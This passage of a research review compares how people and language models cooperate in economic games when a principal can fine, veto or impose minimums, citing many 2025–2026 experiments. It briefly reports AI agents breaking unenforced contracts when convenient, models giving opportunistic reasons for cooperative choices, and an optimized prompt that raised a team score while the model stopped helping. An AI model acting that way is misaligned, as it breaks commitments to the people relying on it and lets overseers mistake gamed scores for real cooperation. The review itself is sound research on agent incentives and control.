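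People in the comparison group behaved very differently when they expected to meet the same partner again. ChatGPT-4 and Claude also exchanged more in the repeated game than in the single round, but Bard did not. The models' reactions to the other player's last move looked largely random. This matters more for the question of control, because a model that does not respond reliably to a partner's generosity is unlikely to respond reliably to a partner who chooses not to impose a fine.

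These results have limited weight today. The models are several generations old, and in the single-round games each request had a model play both sides 30 times in a row, so the receiver never faced an independent sender. The human comparison group was 82 women from an experiment on testosterone.

Later work suggests that a model's generosity in such games depends on how its developers trained it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used versions of two other standard games and a trust game in which the sender either invests or does not, and the receiver either shares the proceeds or keeps them. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated more than its payoffs justified and responded little when the payoffs changed. In a January draft of the paper, Lu and colleagues report that o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering,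 came closer to maximising its own payoff.

GPT-4o was then trained further on a small set of worked examples. One version learned from the choices of a purely self-interested player, and another from those of a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both kept to their new pattern, including in tasks outside the original games. A modest amount of training can change how much a model gives, so models with different training may differ greatly in how much cooperation they could lose.

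GPT-4o responded weakly to payoffs, but it was sensitive to wording. In a simulated market with two sellers, Lu and colleagues used some instructions that hinted at collusion and others that stressed competition. GPT-4o's prices changed more with the wording than either retrained version's did. A notice that a manager may cancel the agent's decisions also changes the wording, so a model like GPT-4o might react to the notice even if the payoff lost through a cancellation had little effect on its choices.

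In *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), some models cooperated while giving opportunistic reasons. The study tested 11 newer models and 50 people on 24 games that mix shared and conflicting interests, and scored their actions, stated reasons and messages separately. The best models matched or beat people on results, but people were more consistent across the three measures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the reasoning and was also one of the models tested, so the reasoning scores are less reliable than the counts of what players did.

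### Contracts that rely on trust and contracts that are enforced

A contract can leave effort to the agent's goodwill or attach a reward or penalty to it. If control can reduce language models' voluntary effort, some should work harder under a contract that relies on their goodwill than under one that enforces a modest level of effort.

Some evidence suggests that language models do not reliably keep unenforced agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then had to carry them out over time. They broke their contracts when it was convenient, and the paper infers that an economy of such agents will need real institutional incentives. The experiments on people suggest that enforcement does hidden harm only where there is goodwill to lose, and an agent that already breaks its word whenever that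 benefits it has little goodwill.

### Paying to uncover another agent's hazard

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measures goodwill more directly. Moral hazard arises when effort is a burden to the party making it and others cannot properly observe that effort. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, an agent can give up a reward to find out about a danger that threatens another agent.

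Each agent has a case with several options of known value, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. The game then proceeds in three steps:

- Each agent either answers a simple question of its own, worth 0.35, or pays a cost *k* to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case. It cannot do both.
- An agent that has paid can post an anonymous warning on a shared board.
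- Each agent reads the board and picks an option in its own case. A correct choice earns it 0.15, and both agents get a further 0.50 if both choose correctly.

In the standard version, the unsafe option also looks the most valuable, so an agent without a warning tends to choose it. An agent that looks up the hazard loses *k* and forgoes 0.35, and most of the benefit may go to someone else.

To find out how closely models follow their own payoff, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script. If the model looked up the hazard, the team was certain to succeed, and if it did not, the team was certain to fail. Malenfant also varied the share α of the team reward that went to the model. With two agents, the team reward is worth 1 in total, so the model's gain from looking up the hazard, compared with answering its own question, is

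α − 0.35 − *k*

A model that cares only about its own payoff should therefore help when its share is above 0.35 + *k*. At a cost of 0.10, that threshold is 0.45. If the model's share is 0.40, helping leaves it 0.05 worse off but gives the other agent 0.60, so the pair gains 0.55. The warehouse agent faces the same kind of choice.

Malenfant tested nine values of *k* and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. For each cost, he found the share at which the model began to help more than half the time. For three models, these shares were close to the predicted boundary.

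| Model | Average distance from the boundary | Helps at a private loss of 0.05 | Helps at break-even | Helps at a private gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Sol behaved almost exactly as a self-interested player would. Two other models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, helped more than half the time at every share and cost, so there was no boundary to measure. Muse still helped 23 percentage points more often when its share was high. For Fable the difference was about 5 points, and the cost of looking up the hazard made no clear difference.

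Across all decisions in which helping left them worse off, Fable helped 97.9% of the time and Opus 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs, since they answered correctly every time Malenfant asked which choice would earn them more. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

Opus helped in only 14.8% of decisions when the loss was 0.05, but in 46.3% of all decisions with a loss, so it must have helped more often, on average, when the loss was larger. One possible explanation is that Opus treats a nearly even choice as a calculation and a lopsided one as a question of someone's safety. That would resemble the change in thinking that Houser and colleagues propose for people, but these averages alone cannot confirm it.

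Fable's readiness to help also depended on the setting. In the full game, with no scripted partner, it looked up the hazard in 55.6% of cases when this was free, in 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.40. The script had guaranteed that helping would work, but in the full game the helper also has to write a usable warning and the other agent has to act on it. Fable's team never succeeded at any cost level, and in the standard setting about half of its play broke the required format. Some of its failure to help therefore probably came from trouble with the procedure, although at higher costs it clearly chose its own reward.

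Sol moved in the opposite direction: it looked purely self-interested with a scripted partner but came much closer to serving the pair in the full game. In that game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff stops helping once the cost exceeds 0.15, even if its partner helps, while the pair benefits from mutual help up to a cost of 0.30. Sol still helped in 70% of cases at 0.30 and stopped almost completely by 0.40. Neither model's result should be treated as a fixed trait.

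The game also shows that team success can be a misleading measure of cooperativeness. Malenfant rewrote the models' instructions with an automated method to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but Muse almost stopped helping, as the rate at which it looked up hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions worked because the most valuable-looking option in the game was the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A second method, which rewarded looking up the hazard only if this improved the outcome, got Muse to help every time.

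### Adding a fine or a veto to the hazard game

The payoffs in this game are only numbers in a prompt, so Sol loses nothing when *k* rises, yet its choices follow *k* closely. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a contract as an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on the contract's terms, and proposes measuring this rather than assuming it. By that standard, the stated payoffs are a real incentive for Sol, but they were barely one for Fable when it played with a scripted partner.

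Malenfant did not include fines, but his payoffs make it easy to work out what one should do. Suppose a principal deducts *f* from an agent that answers its own question instead of looking up the hazard. A self-interested agent now helps when its share is above

0.35 + *k* − *f*

At a cost of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, helping loses 0.05. A fine of 0.02 leaves it a loss, and a fine of 0.10 turns it into a gain. If Sol's pattern held, the smaller fine would change nothing and the larger one would make Sol help almost every time. The principal would have little voluntary help to lose, because Sol gave none at that share.

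Fable already helped at a loss 97.9% of the time, so a fine could raise that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points but could lower it much more. Opus helped 46.3% of the time, so its rate could rise or fall substantially. The nearest equivalent of the weak fines that led people to return nothing would be a small fine that leaves helping unprofitable. Such a fine gives a self-interested agent no new reason to refuse, so if Fable helped less after the principal introduced it, the payoffs could not explain the drop.

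A veto would change the calculation differently. If a principal lets the agent's warning through with probability *p*, and the agent bears the cost either way, its expected share of the team reward falls to *p*α. A self-interested agent then needs a share of at least

(0.35 + *k*) / *p*

At a cost of 0.10, a principal who blocks one warning in four raises the boundary from 0.45 to 0.60. Sol would help less in that range even if the veto did not change its motives. Before attributing a reduction in help to anything like resentment, an experimenter would have to rule out this effect, for example by giving the principal a veto that the agent knows will not be used.

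The experiments by Ou, Lu and Malenfant do not include that comparison, which made the renounced fine so informative in Bonn. In their games, nobody can choose to use or give up a power to sanction the model. Fable's willingness to help at a loss therefore corresponds to the Bonn receivers' behaviour when no fine was available. The games do not measure how far that willingness would fall under a threat of sanction, or rise if a principal gave up the power to impose one.

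## Punishment and minimum contributions in public-goods games

Researchers have run public-goods games with and without a sanction, using both people and language models. These games have no principal, so they are less like the warehouse example than the control game is. But unlike the trust games on language models, they show what the same model contributes when other players can punish it and when they cannot.

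### How people respond when other players can punish them

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* that, without punishment, people contribute about half of their tokens in a single round, and their contributions fall to nearly zero over repeated rounds.

Punishment by other players can reverse this decline, and many people are willing to pay to punish. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* cites Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment as evidence that people punish selfish players out of anger and that such punishment promotes cooperation.

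In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) reports results for 96 people in St. Gallen who played ten rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round when punishment was impossible. In the human studies Teo cites, people contributed 3.0 tokens in the last round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

The gain from punishment depends on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished mainly low contributors, while others punished high contributors just as much. In some places, this "antisocial" punishment was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. They found more of it in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. According to *Understanding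 and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich cooperated readily, whereas many in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves.

### Compulsory minimums and rules a group votes for

A compulsory minimum is closer to the control game because it limits the players before they choose. In *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) tested two minimums on 144 participants at Renmin University in Beijing. The game had the usual four players and 20 tokens, but each token contributed paid every player 0.6 instead of 0.4. Each participant played twice, with different partners each time, once without a minimum and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens. Half played with the minimum first.

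The control game's two measures, the enforced gain and the hidden cost, apply here too. The last two rows of the table follow from the averages Kocher and colleagues report.

| | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without the minimum | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| Average contribution with the minimum | 7.69 | 10.92 |
| People who freely gave the minimum or less | 0.36 → 4.50 | 2.90 → 9.40 |
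| People who freely gave more than the minimum | 10.76 → 9.10 | 12.40 → 12.00 |
| Enforced gain | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| Hidden cost | 0.39 | −0.77 |

The low minimum led generous people to contribute less, as in Zurich. But the people it constrained gave more than it required, which made up for much of the loss. With the minimum of 7, contributions rose by more than the rule enforced, so the hidden cost was negative.

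Some of the movement within each group may be chance. People who happen to choose a low number once tend to choose a higher one next time, and the reverse, so the two groups would have drifted towards each other even if the minimum had no effect. This does not affect the averages across all participants, which show at most a small hidden cost. Kessler and Leider's check also shows no net movement down to the minimum. About 31% of participants freely contributed 2 or less, and 29% contributed exactly 2 when it was the minimum. In Zurich, the lowest minimum had caused a large movement down to it.

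Kocher and colleagues suggest that people treat the minimum as a reference point, so a low minimum leads generous contributors to give less and a high one can lead others to give more. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* similarly finds that minimums act as norms. Neither explanation depends on people resenting the rule. Players also have less to resent than in the control game, because the rule applies to everyone and no player chose it.

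Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, found a clearer negative effect. Their participants decided how much of their money to spend on offsetting carbon emissions, first freely and then under minimums of 10% and 30%. The lower minimum reduced the average contribution and the higher one increased it. Under both, people who had freely given more than the minimum gave less than before, and the rest raised their contributions only to the minimum.

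The generous participants also expected others in their group to cut back more than they did, so part of the fall may come from pessimism about other people rather than anger at the rule. Because everyone chose freely first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the minimum from a general loss of generosity the second time. No participant earned anything from the offsets, so this experiment measures charity more than cooperation within a group.

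The evidence is mixed on whether people accept a rule more readily when they had a say in it. In Abraham and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether a majority vote or a random draw decided between the two minimums. Kocher and colleagues ran a second experiment in which one randomly selected member's choice decided whether the minimum applied. Generous people then cut back less, but the others also exceeded the minimum by less. Abraham and colleagues mention an earlier study by Isaac and Norton in which a minimum that the group chose raised contributions substantially.

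In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman reported an experiment in which a rule penalising defection raised cooperation more when the players had voted for it than when a computer imposed it. The computer sometimes disregarded the votes, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way. This comparison matters because cooperative people may be more likely to vote for such rules, which would make voting look more effective than it is.

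### Adding punishment to a game between language models

Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, ran the ten-round game on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model. In one condition, each copy could give the others up to 10 punishment points after seeing their contributions. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target did not learn which copy had given it.

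Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable in this game. A player gains 0.6 by keeping a token, so one punishment point cancels the gain of 3 from keeping five tokens. If players give more than one point for every five tokens kept, even a selfish player does best by contributing.

| Parameters (billions) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
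|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

With punishment, contributions fell slightly at every model size, while in people they rise by about 12 tokens. This comparison overstates the difference, because people's contributions nearly vanish without punishment, whereas Teo's models contributed slightly more as the rounds went on. The 7-billion-parameter model already contributed 15.56 tokens in the last round without punishment, so punishment could have added at most 4.44. Every model could still have contributed more with punishment, but none did. Teo does not report whether the decreases are larger than chance would produce.

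The last column shows whom the models punished. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment than low contributors, as they did from the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 32-billion model mostly punished low contributors. Teo argues that the antisocial punishment of high contributors was a reflex, because models that were punished in one round did not punish more in the next, and because the bias against high contributors was there from the start. The 1.5- and 14-billion models did show this bias from the start, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors more in the first round.

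These figures are rough. A program converted the models' written answers into points and counted any answer it could not read as zero.

### Renaming the punishment

If a negative response to the idea of punishment lowered the models' contributions, a milder name for the sanction should have raised them. Teo tested this on four of the models by calling the same sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The table above shows the results for "deduction".

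| Parameters (billions) | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest of the four names produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes. Teo concludes that contributions fell because of the sanction's economic cost, not the name's associations.

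The test is evidence against the idea that the models simply dislike the word "punishment". It gives little support to the cost explanation, because the cost was the same in all four versions and Teo would have had to vary it to show that it matters. The name also made a large difference, though not in the expected direction. At three of the four model sizes, the gap between the highest and lowest results across names was larger than the fall that Teo attributes to the sanction. When the sanction was called a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without any sanction.

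The models also may not have known about the punishment when they decided how much to contribute. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt the models received, and none of the contribution prompts in it mentions punishment. If the appendix is complete, a model could learn of past punishment only from its record of earlier rounds, which lists contributions and earnings, so it could not respond to the threat in the first round.

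The study is a working draft by a single author. It is the most direct comparison here of language models with and without a sanction, but it used Qwen 2.5, which dates from 2024, so it cannot show how current models would respond.

### Models that choose whether to allow sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose whether to play under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other or a group without that option. Each copy then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's project, which paid out 1.6 times the total in equal shares.

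| Player | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Share contributing 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
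| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3, contributed less than the other four. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, and by the end about 93% of them chose the group with sanctions. People punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite.

These results show no general aversion to sanctions. Three of the four models without extended reasoning chose the group with sanctions almost every time. When explaining their choice of group, the most cooperative models mentioned having some control over how the game went 68.5% of the time. But the models chose to be subject to these sanctions, which applied to everyone equally and which they could use themselves, and people object least to control under such conditions. As the experimenters describe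 the rules, members of the group with sanctions also received 20 extra tokens a round and kept what they did not spend, so some models may have joined for the tokens.

The experiment cannot show that sanctions raised contributions either, because a cooperative model may both prefer sanctions and contribute a lot. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did vary the punishment itself for two models. Llama contributed between 18 and 19 tokens whether punishing cost little or a lot, and whether it hurt the target a little or a lot. o1-mini's contributions ranged from 3.3 to 6.1 tokens, but each variation had only one run, and its results varied widely anyway.

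### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning in a single-round game. Each of four players contributed either everything or nothing, and contributions were doubled before the players shared them. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
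|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99 | 93 |

The pairs of models may differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its rate of cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. The rate also fell by more than half when they asked it to reconsider its first answer. But the steps, which GPT-4o generated itself, may have pushed it towards selfishness. In Li and Shirado's example, the last step included the instruction to "ensure self-interest".

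Reasoning does not always have this effect. Claude's rate hardly changed, and in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, although the highest level had only one run.

If a notice about sanctions prompts a model to think longer about its payoffs, it may contribute less for that reason alone. Houser and colleagues proposed something similar for people, who may become more calculating when they could be fined. Nobody appears to have tested whether sanctions make models reason for longer.

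Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played ten rounds. GPT-4o contributed almost every time at first but cut back when it played with o1, and it cut back more in groups with more copies of o1. The o1 copies contributed more when they played with GPT-4o. Both models therefore responded to how others behaved toward the group, which a model would have to do before it could respond to control by reducing its effort. The pattern could be reciprocity, but a model that copied the average contribution would behave in much the same way.

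### Contributions that stay the same when the stakes change

A model may also contribute out of habit, regardless of the consequences. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, every player loses all remaining units with probability *p*.

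An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two amounts are equal when *p* is one-half, so meeting the target is better for the group than paying nothing only when *p* is higher than that.

In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Those contributions helped nobody, so they don't count as cooperative in the sense used here, even though they look the same as cooperative ones.

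Huynh and colleagues then reworded the instructions in neutral terms and told the models that only their own final cash mattered. The neutral wording alone had made little difference to most models' payments at zero risk.

| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, told only own cash matters | 10% risk, told only own cash matters | 90% risk, told only own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
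| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a stated goal, most models contributed much less or nothing when there was no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Claude and Gemini contributed the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%, but a very risk-averse player might also do this.

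Misunderstanding the game does not seem to explain the flat payments. When asked separately during the original version of the game, Claude, Gemini and Luna usually identified which strategy earned more and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments stayed about the same.

The models responded more to other players than to the level of risk. When one copy of a model played with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Teo's largest model also responded to other players. When told what the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each token they gave, much as cooperative people do. But when told that it was playing the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the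 settings tested.

### Resentment and simpler explanations

The fall in Teo's experiment is poor evidence of a hidden cost of control. That effect arises when somebody decides to control others, and no player in this game did. The experimenter added the punishment stage for everyone, so the models had no reason to take it as a sign of distrust. Resentment would also be hard to reconcile with the results for the word "punishment", or with the lack of retaliation by punished models. If the contribution prompts never mentioned punishment, the models had very little to resent.

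Teo's own explanation, that punishment makes the game costlier, is incomplete. Paying to punish others reduces a model's earnings but not what it can contribute, because it receives 20 new tokens each round. Punishment changes the return on contributing only if it depends on how much the target gave, as it did for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If Teo's measure counts punishment points, each extra token contributed drew 0.62 more points, which took away another 1.86 tokens. The net cost of contributing a token would then rise from 0.6 tokens to about 2.5. A model that detected this would have a good reason to contribute less, even without resentment.

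This fits five of the six sizes. Contributions fell by about 2 tokens in the three models that mainly punished high contributors, and by about half a token or less in the 0.5-billion and 32-billion models, which did not. The exception is the 3-billion model, which had the largest fall but punished high and low contributors alike. Contributions in the 32-billion model did not rise even though its punishment made contributing profitable. It gave low contributors 0.25 extra punishment points for each token withheld, and 0.2 would have been enough.

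Confusion could explain some of this, particularly in the small models. A model that misinterprets the punishment stage might give points to whoever has the highest number, perhaps treating the points as a reward. Teo's renaming test does not rule this out, because "points", the most ambiguous of the four words, produced the lowest contributions at two of the four model sizes.

A fixed habit of play best explains why punishment failed to raise contributions. The models in Teo's experiment were not lowering their contributions, so there was no decline for punishment to stop. Those that Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing similar amounts even when the stakes changed completely. Habit does not explain why contributions fell slightly with punishment, but renaming the sanction often changed contributions by more than that.

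A model with such a habit would probably also contribute the same amount under a manager's veto. An experimenter might then conclude that the model does not mind being controlled, when in fact the veto had no effect on its choice.

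## A veto in its simplest form, the ultimatum game

The simplest experiment with a veto compares two games about dividing money. In the dictator game, a proposer divides a sum with a receiver, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes the same choice, but the receiver can veto the division, in which case both get nothing. The games are otherwise the same, so the difference between what a player gives in each measures the veto's effect on that player's giving.

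With 100 units to divide, a selfish dictator keeps all 100. A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game offers 1, because a selfish receiver prefers 1 to nothing. Among selfish players, the veto therefore gains the receiver only 1 unit.

### What people offer with and without the veto

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game, which has no veto, with and without real money. When players could earn real money, outcomes clearly differed between the games, and doubling the sum did not change this. Cooper and Kagel (2013) report in their survey *Other-Regarding Preferences* that the most common offer in this study was an equal split with the veto and zero without it. A smaller group of dictators gave half.

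Later experiments mostly gave similar results. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, in *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 results from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games. They included only games between two anonymous people, for real money, in which the proposer could choose from at least eight amounts. The table, from a conference version of the paper, gives the share of the money that proposers offered.

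| | Ultimatum game | Dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all results | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16.2 points |
| Corrected for publication bias | 42.6% | 30.6% | 12.0 points |
| Predicted for the least developed country | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 points |
| Predicted for the most developed country | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 points |

Adding the veto raises the average offer by 12 to 16 percentage points. The effect is larger in rich countries, mainly because proposers there give less when the other player has no veto. In the least developed country, the difference could be due to chance.

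Experiments in poorer countries more often took place outside a laboratory, which may explain part of this contrast. In one version of the analysis, dictators gave about 6 points less in laboratories than elsewhere, while proposers facing a veto offered about 3 points more. Dictators still gave less in richer countries after the researchers controlled for the setting.

### Fear of rejection and fairness

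When the receiver can veto, an offer of 40 out of 100 can come from a fair-minded proposer or a selfish one. If a third of receivers rejected an offer of 30 and nobody rejected 40, a proposer who offered 30 would keep 70 two-thirds of the time, or about 47 on average. Offering 40 would guarantee 60, so a proposer who cared only about money would offer 40. Cooper and Kagel put the most profitable offer in real experiments at around 40% to 45% of the total, close to what people offer.

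The dictator game separates the two motives by removing the risk of rejection. What people still give reflects fairness or some other concern for the receiver. They give more when the receiver can reject the offer, and this increase is mostly strategic. The conference paper calls the increase a "strategic gift", which arises only when proposers believe that the receiver would reject what they would freely give.

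Cooper and Kagel describe a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which receivers stated the lowest offer they would accept. This minimum was lower when a computer drew the offer at random than when a person who stood to gain made it. Receivers therefore use the veto partly to punish unkindness, so a proposer has to anticipate how they will see the offer.

This affects language models that make offers to people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate 11 ways of splitting £10 were in a dictator game. About half read that a person had chosen the split, and the others that a language model had chosen it for a person. The researchers paid participants for guessing the most common rating, to encourage honest estimates of the social norm. Participants rated the model's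 splits as less appropriate overall, although the most common answers did not change. In a second experiment, participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person.

The paper also cites earlier work in which people demanded more from a language model than from a person before accepting an offer. A model that bargains with people may therefore have to offer more than a human proposer would, even if the veto doesn't change its motives.

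### How a higher average can hide a hidden cost

The rise in average offers does not show that everyone gives more under a veto. Suppose one proposer would give 10 of 100 without a veto and another would give 50, and both know the receiver will reject anything below 40.

| Proposer | Free gift | Offer if the veto changes only the payoffs | Actual offer under the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less generous | 10 | 40 | 40 |
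| More generous | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 40 |

The average rises from 30 to 40, although the generous proposer now gives 10 less. If the veto had changed only the payoffs, that proposer would have kept giving 50, since the receiver would certainly have accepted it. In the terms used earlier for minimums, the enforced gain is 15 and the hidden cost is 5.

Let *v* be the amount a proposer would give if the receiver had no veto, and *a* the smallest offer the receiver will accept. If the veto does not change the proposer's motives, they offer the larger of *v* and *a*. If *v* is below *a*, the proposer offers *a* whether or not they mind the veto, because a lower offer would leave them with nothing. Only a proposer whose *v* is above *a* can offer less than *v* without risking rejection, and so show that the veto has made them less generous.

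Few people give enough for this effect to be large. The most profitable offer in the ultimatum game is around 40% to 45%, and the generous dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment typically gave half, so they could cut their gifts by only about 5 to 10 percentage points before seriously risking rejection. Even a strong dislike of the veto would therefore lower their offers only slightly, and a much larger increase from less generous proposers would hide that drop in the average.

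The combined results cannot show that drop, because Cochard and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants had already played another game. The exclusion kept one game from influencing the other, but it also means that different people played the two games. To find out who gives less under a veto, researchers would have to compare each person's choices in both games.

The best evidence of a hidden drawback comes from comparing vetoes of different strengths. *Less power or powerless* (2008) varied the receiver's power in a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as the receiver's power shrank, but they were higher when the receiver had no power than when the receiver had a little. According to the study, proposers saw the situation differently when the receiver was powerless and felt responsible for that person.

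This resembles the results for low minimums and weak fines, which also reduced generosity without forcing people to give much. But the explanation is different, because proposers need not resent the veto or see it as distrust to stop feeling responsible for a receiver who can defend themselves. If learned agents behaved the same way, a veto that rarely has consequences could reduce their generosity more than a strong one.

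### What twelve language models offered

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compared twelve language models with people in several games, including both of these. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model normally played six runs of 50 separate ultimatum games. Copies of the same model took both roles and had 100 points to divide in each game.

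For comparison, people offered an average of 40% in the ultimatum game and gave an average of 28% in the dictator game. A model counted as matching people if the 90% confidence interval for its average lay entirely within 5 percentage points of the human figure. Bin Tareaf fixed this margin before running the models.

| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Difference from the human average |
|---|---|---|
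| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | +20 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | +11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | +10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | +10 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | +10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | +9 |
| Phi3-mini | 49 | +9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | −18 |
| Gemma2-9B | 22 | −18 |
| R1-7B | 20 | −20 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average. The twelve models together averaged 42.5, very close to the human figure, but only because eight offered about half or more and three offered around a fifth. A study that tested just one of these models could therefore conclude that language models are more generous than people, less generous, or about the same.

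Even the match may be superficial. Qwen2.5-14B's average offer rounded to 40 points in every run, so it probably made the same offer almost every time. Four other models had averages just as constant. People's offers vary much more, and a fixed offer could come from what the model learned about the game in training rather than from weighing fairness against the risk of rejection.

Only one of the twelve models matched the human average in the ultimatum game, and none did in the dictator game. These results do not show that a veto makes models behave more like people.

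### What would count as a change

The article does not give each model's average gift in the dictator game, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much, or even in which direction, the veto changed any model's offers. Qwen3-14B, for example, offered 50 under the veto. A free gift of either 20 or 60 would have failed to match the human average, but the veto would have raised its giving by 30 points in the first case and lowered it by 10 in the second. Bin Tareaf has released the complete record of the runs, which should make it possible to calculate these changes.

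A second part of the study helps to interpret such changes once they are calculated. Bin Tareaf showed each model, as receiver, a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 to estimate the threshold at which the model switched from rejecting to accepting. For four models, the article gives this threshold in the ordinary game and the average offer.

| Model | Average offer as proposer | Acceptance threshold as receiver | Offer above the threshold |
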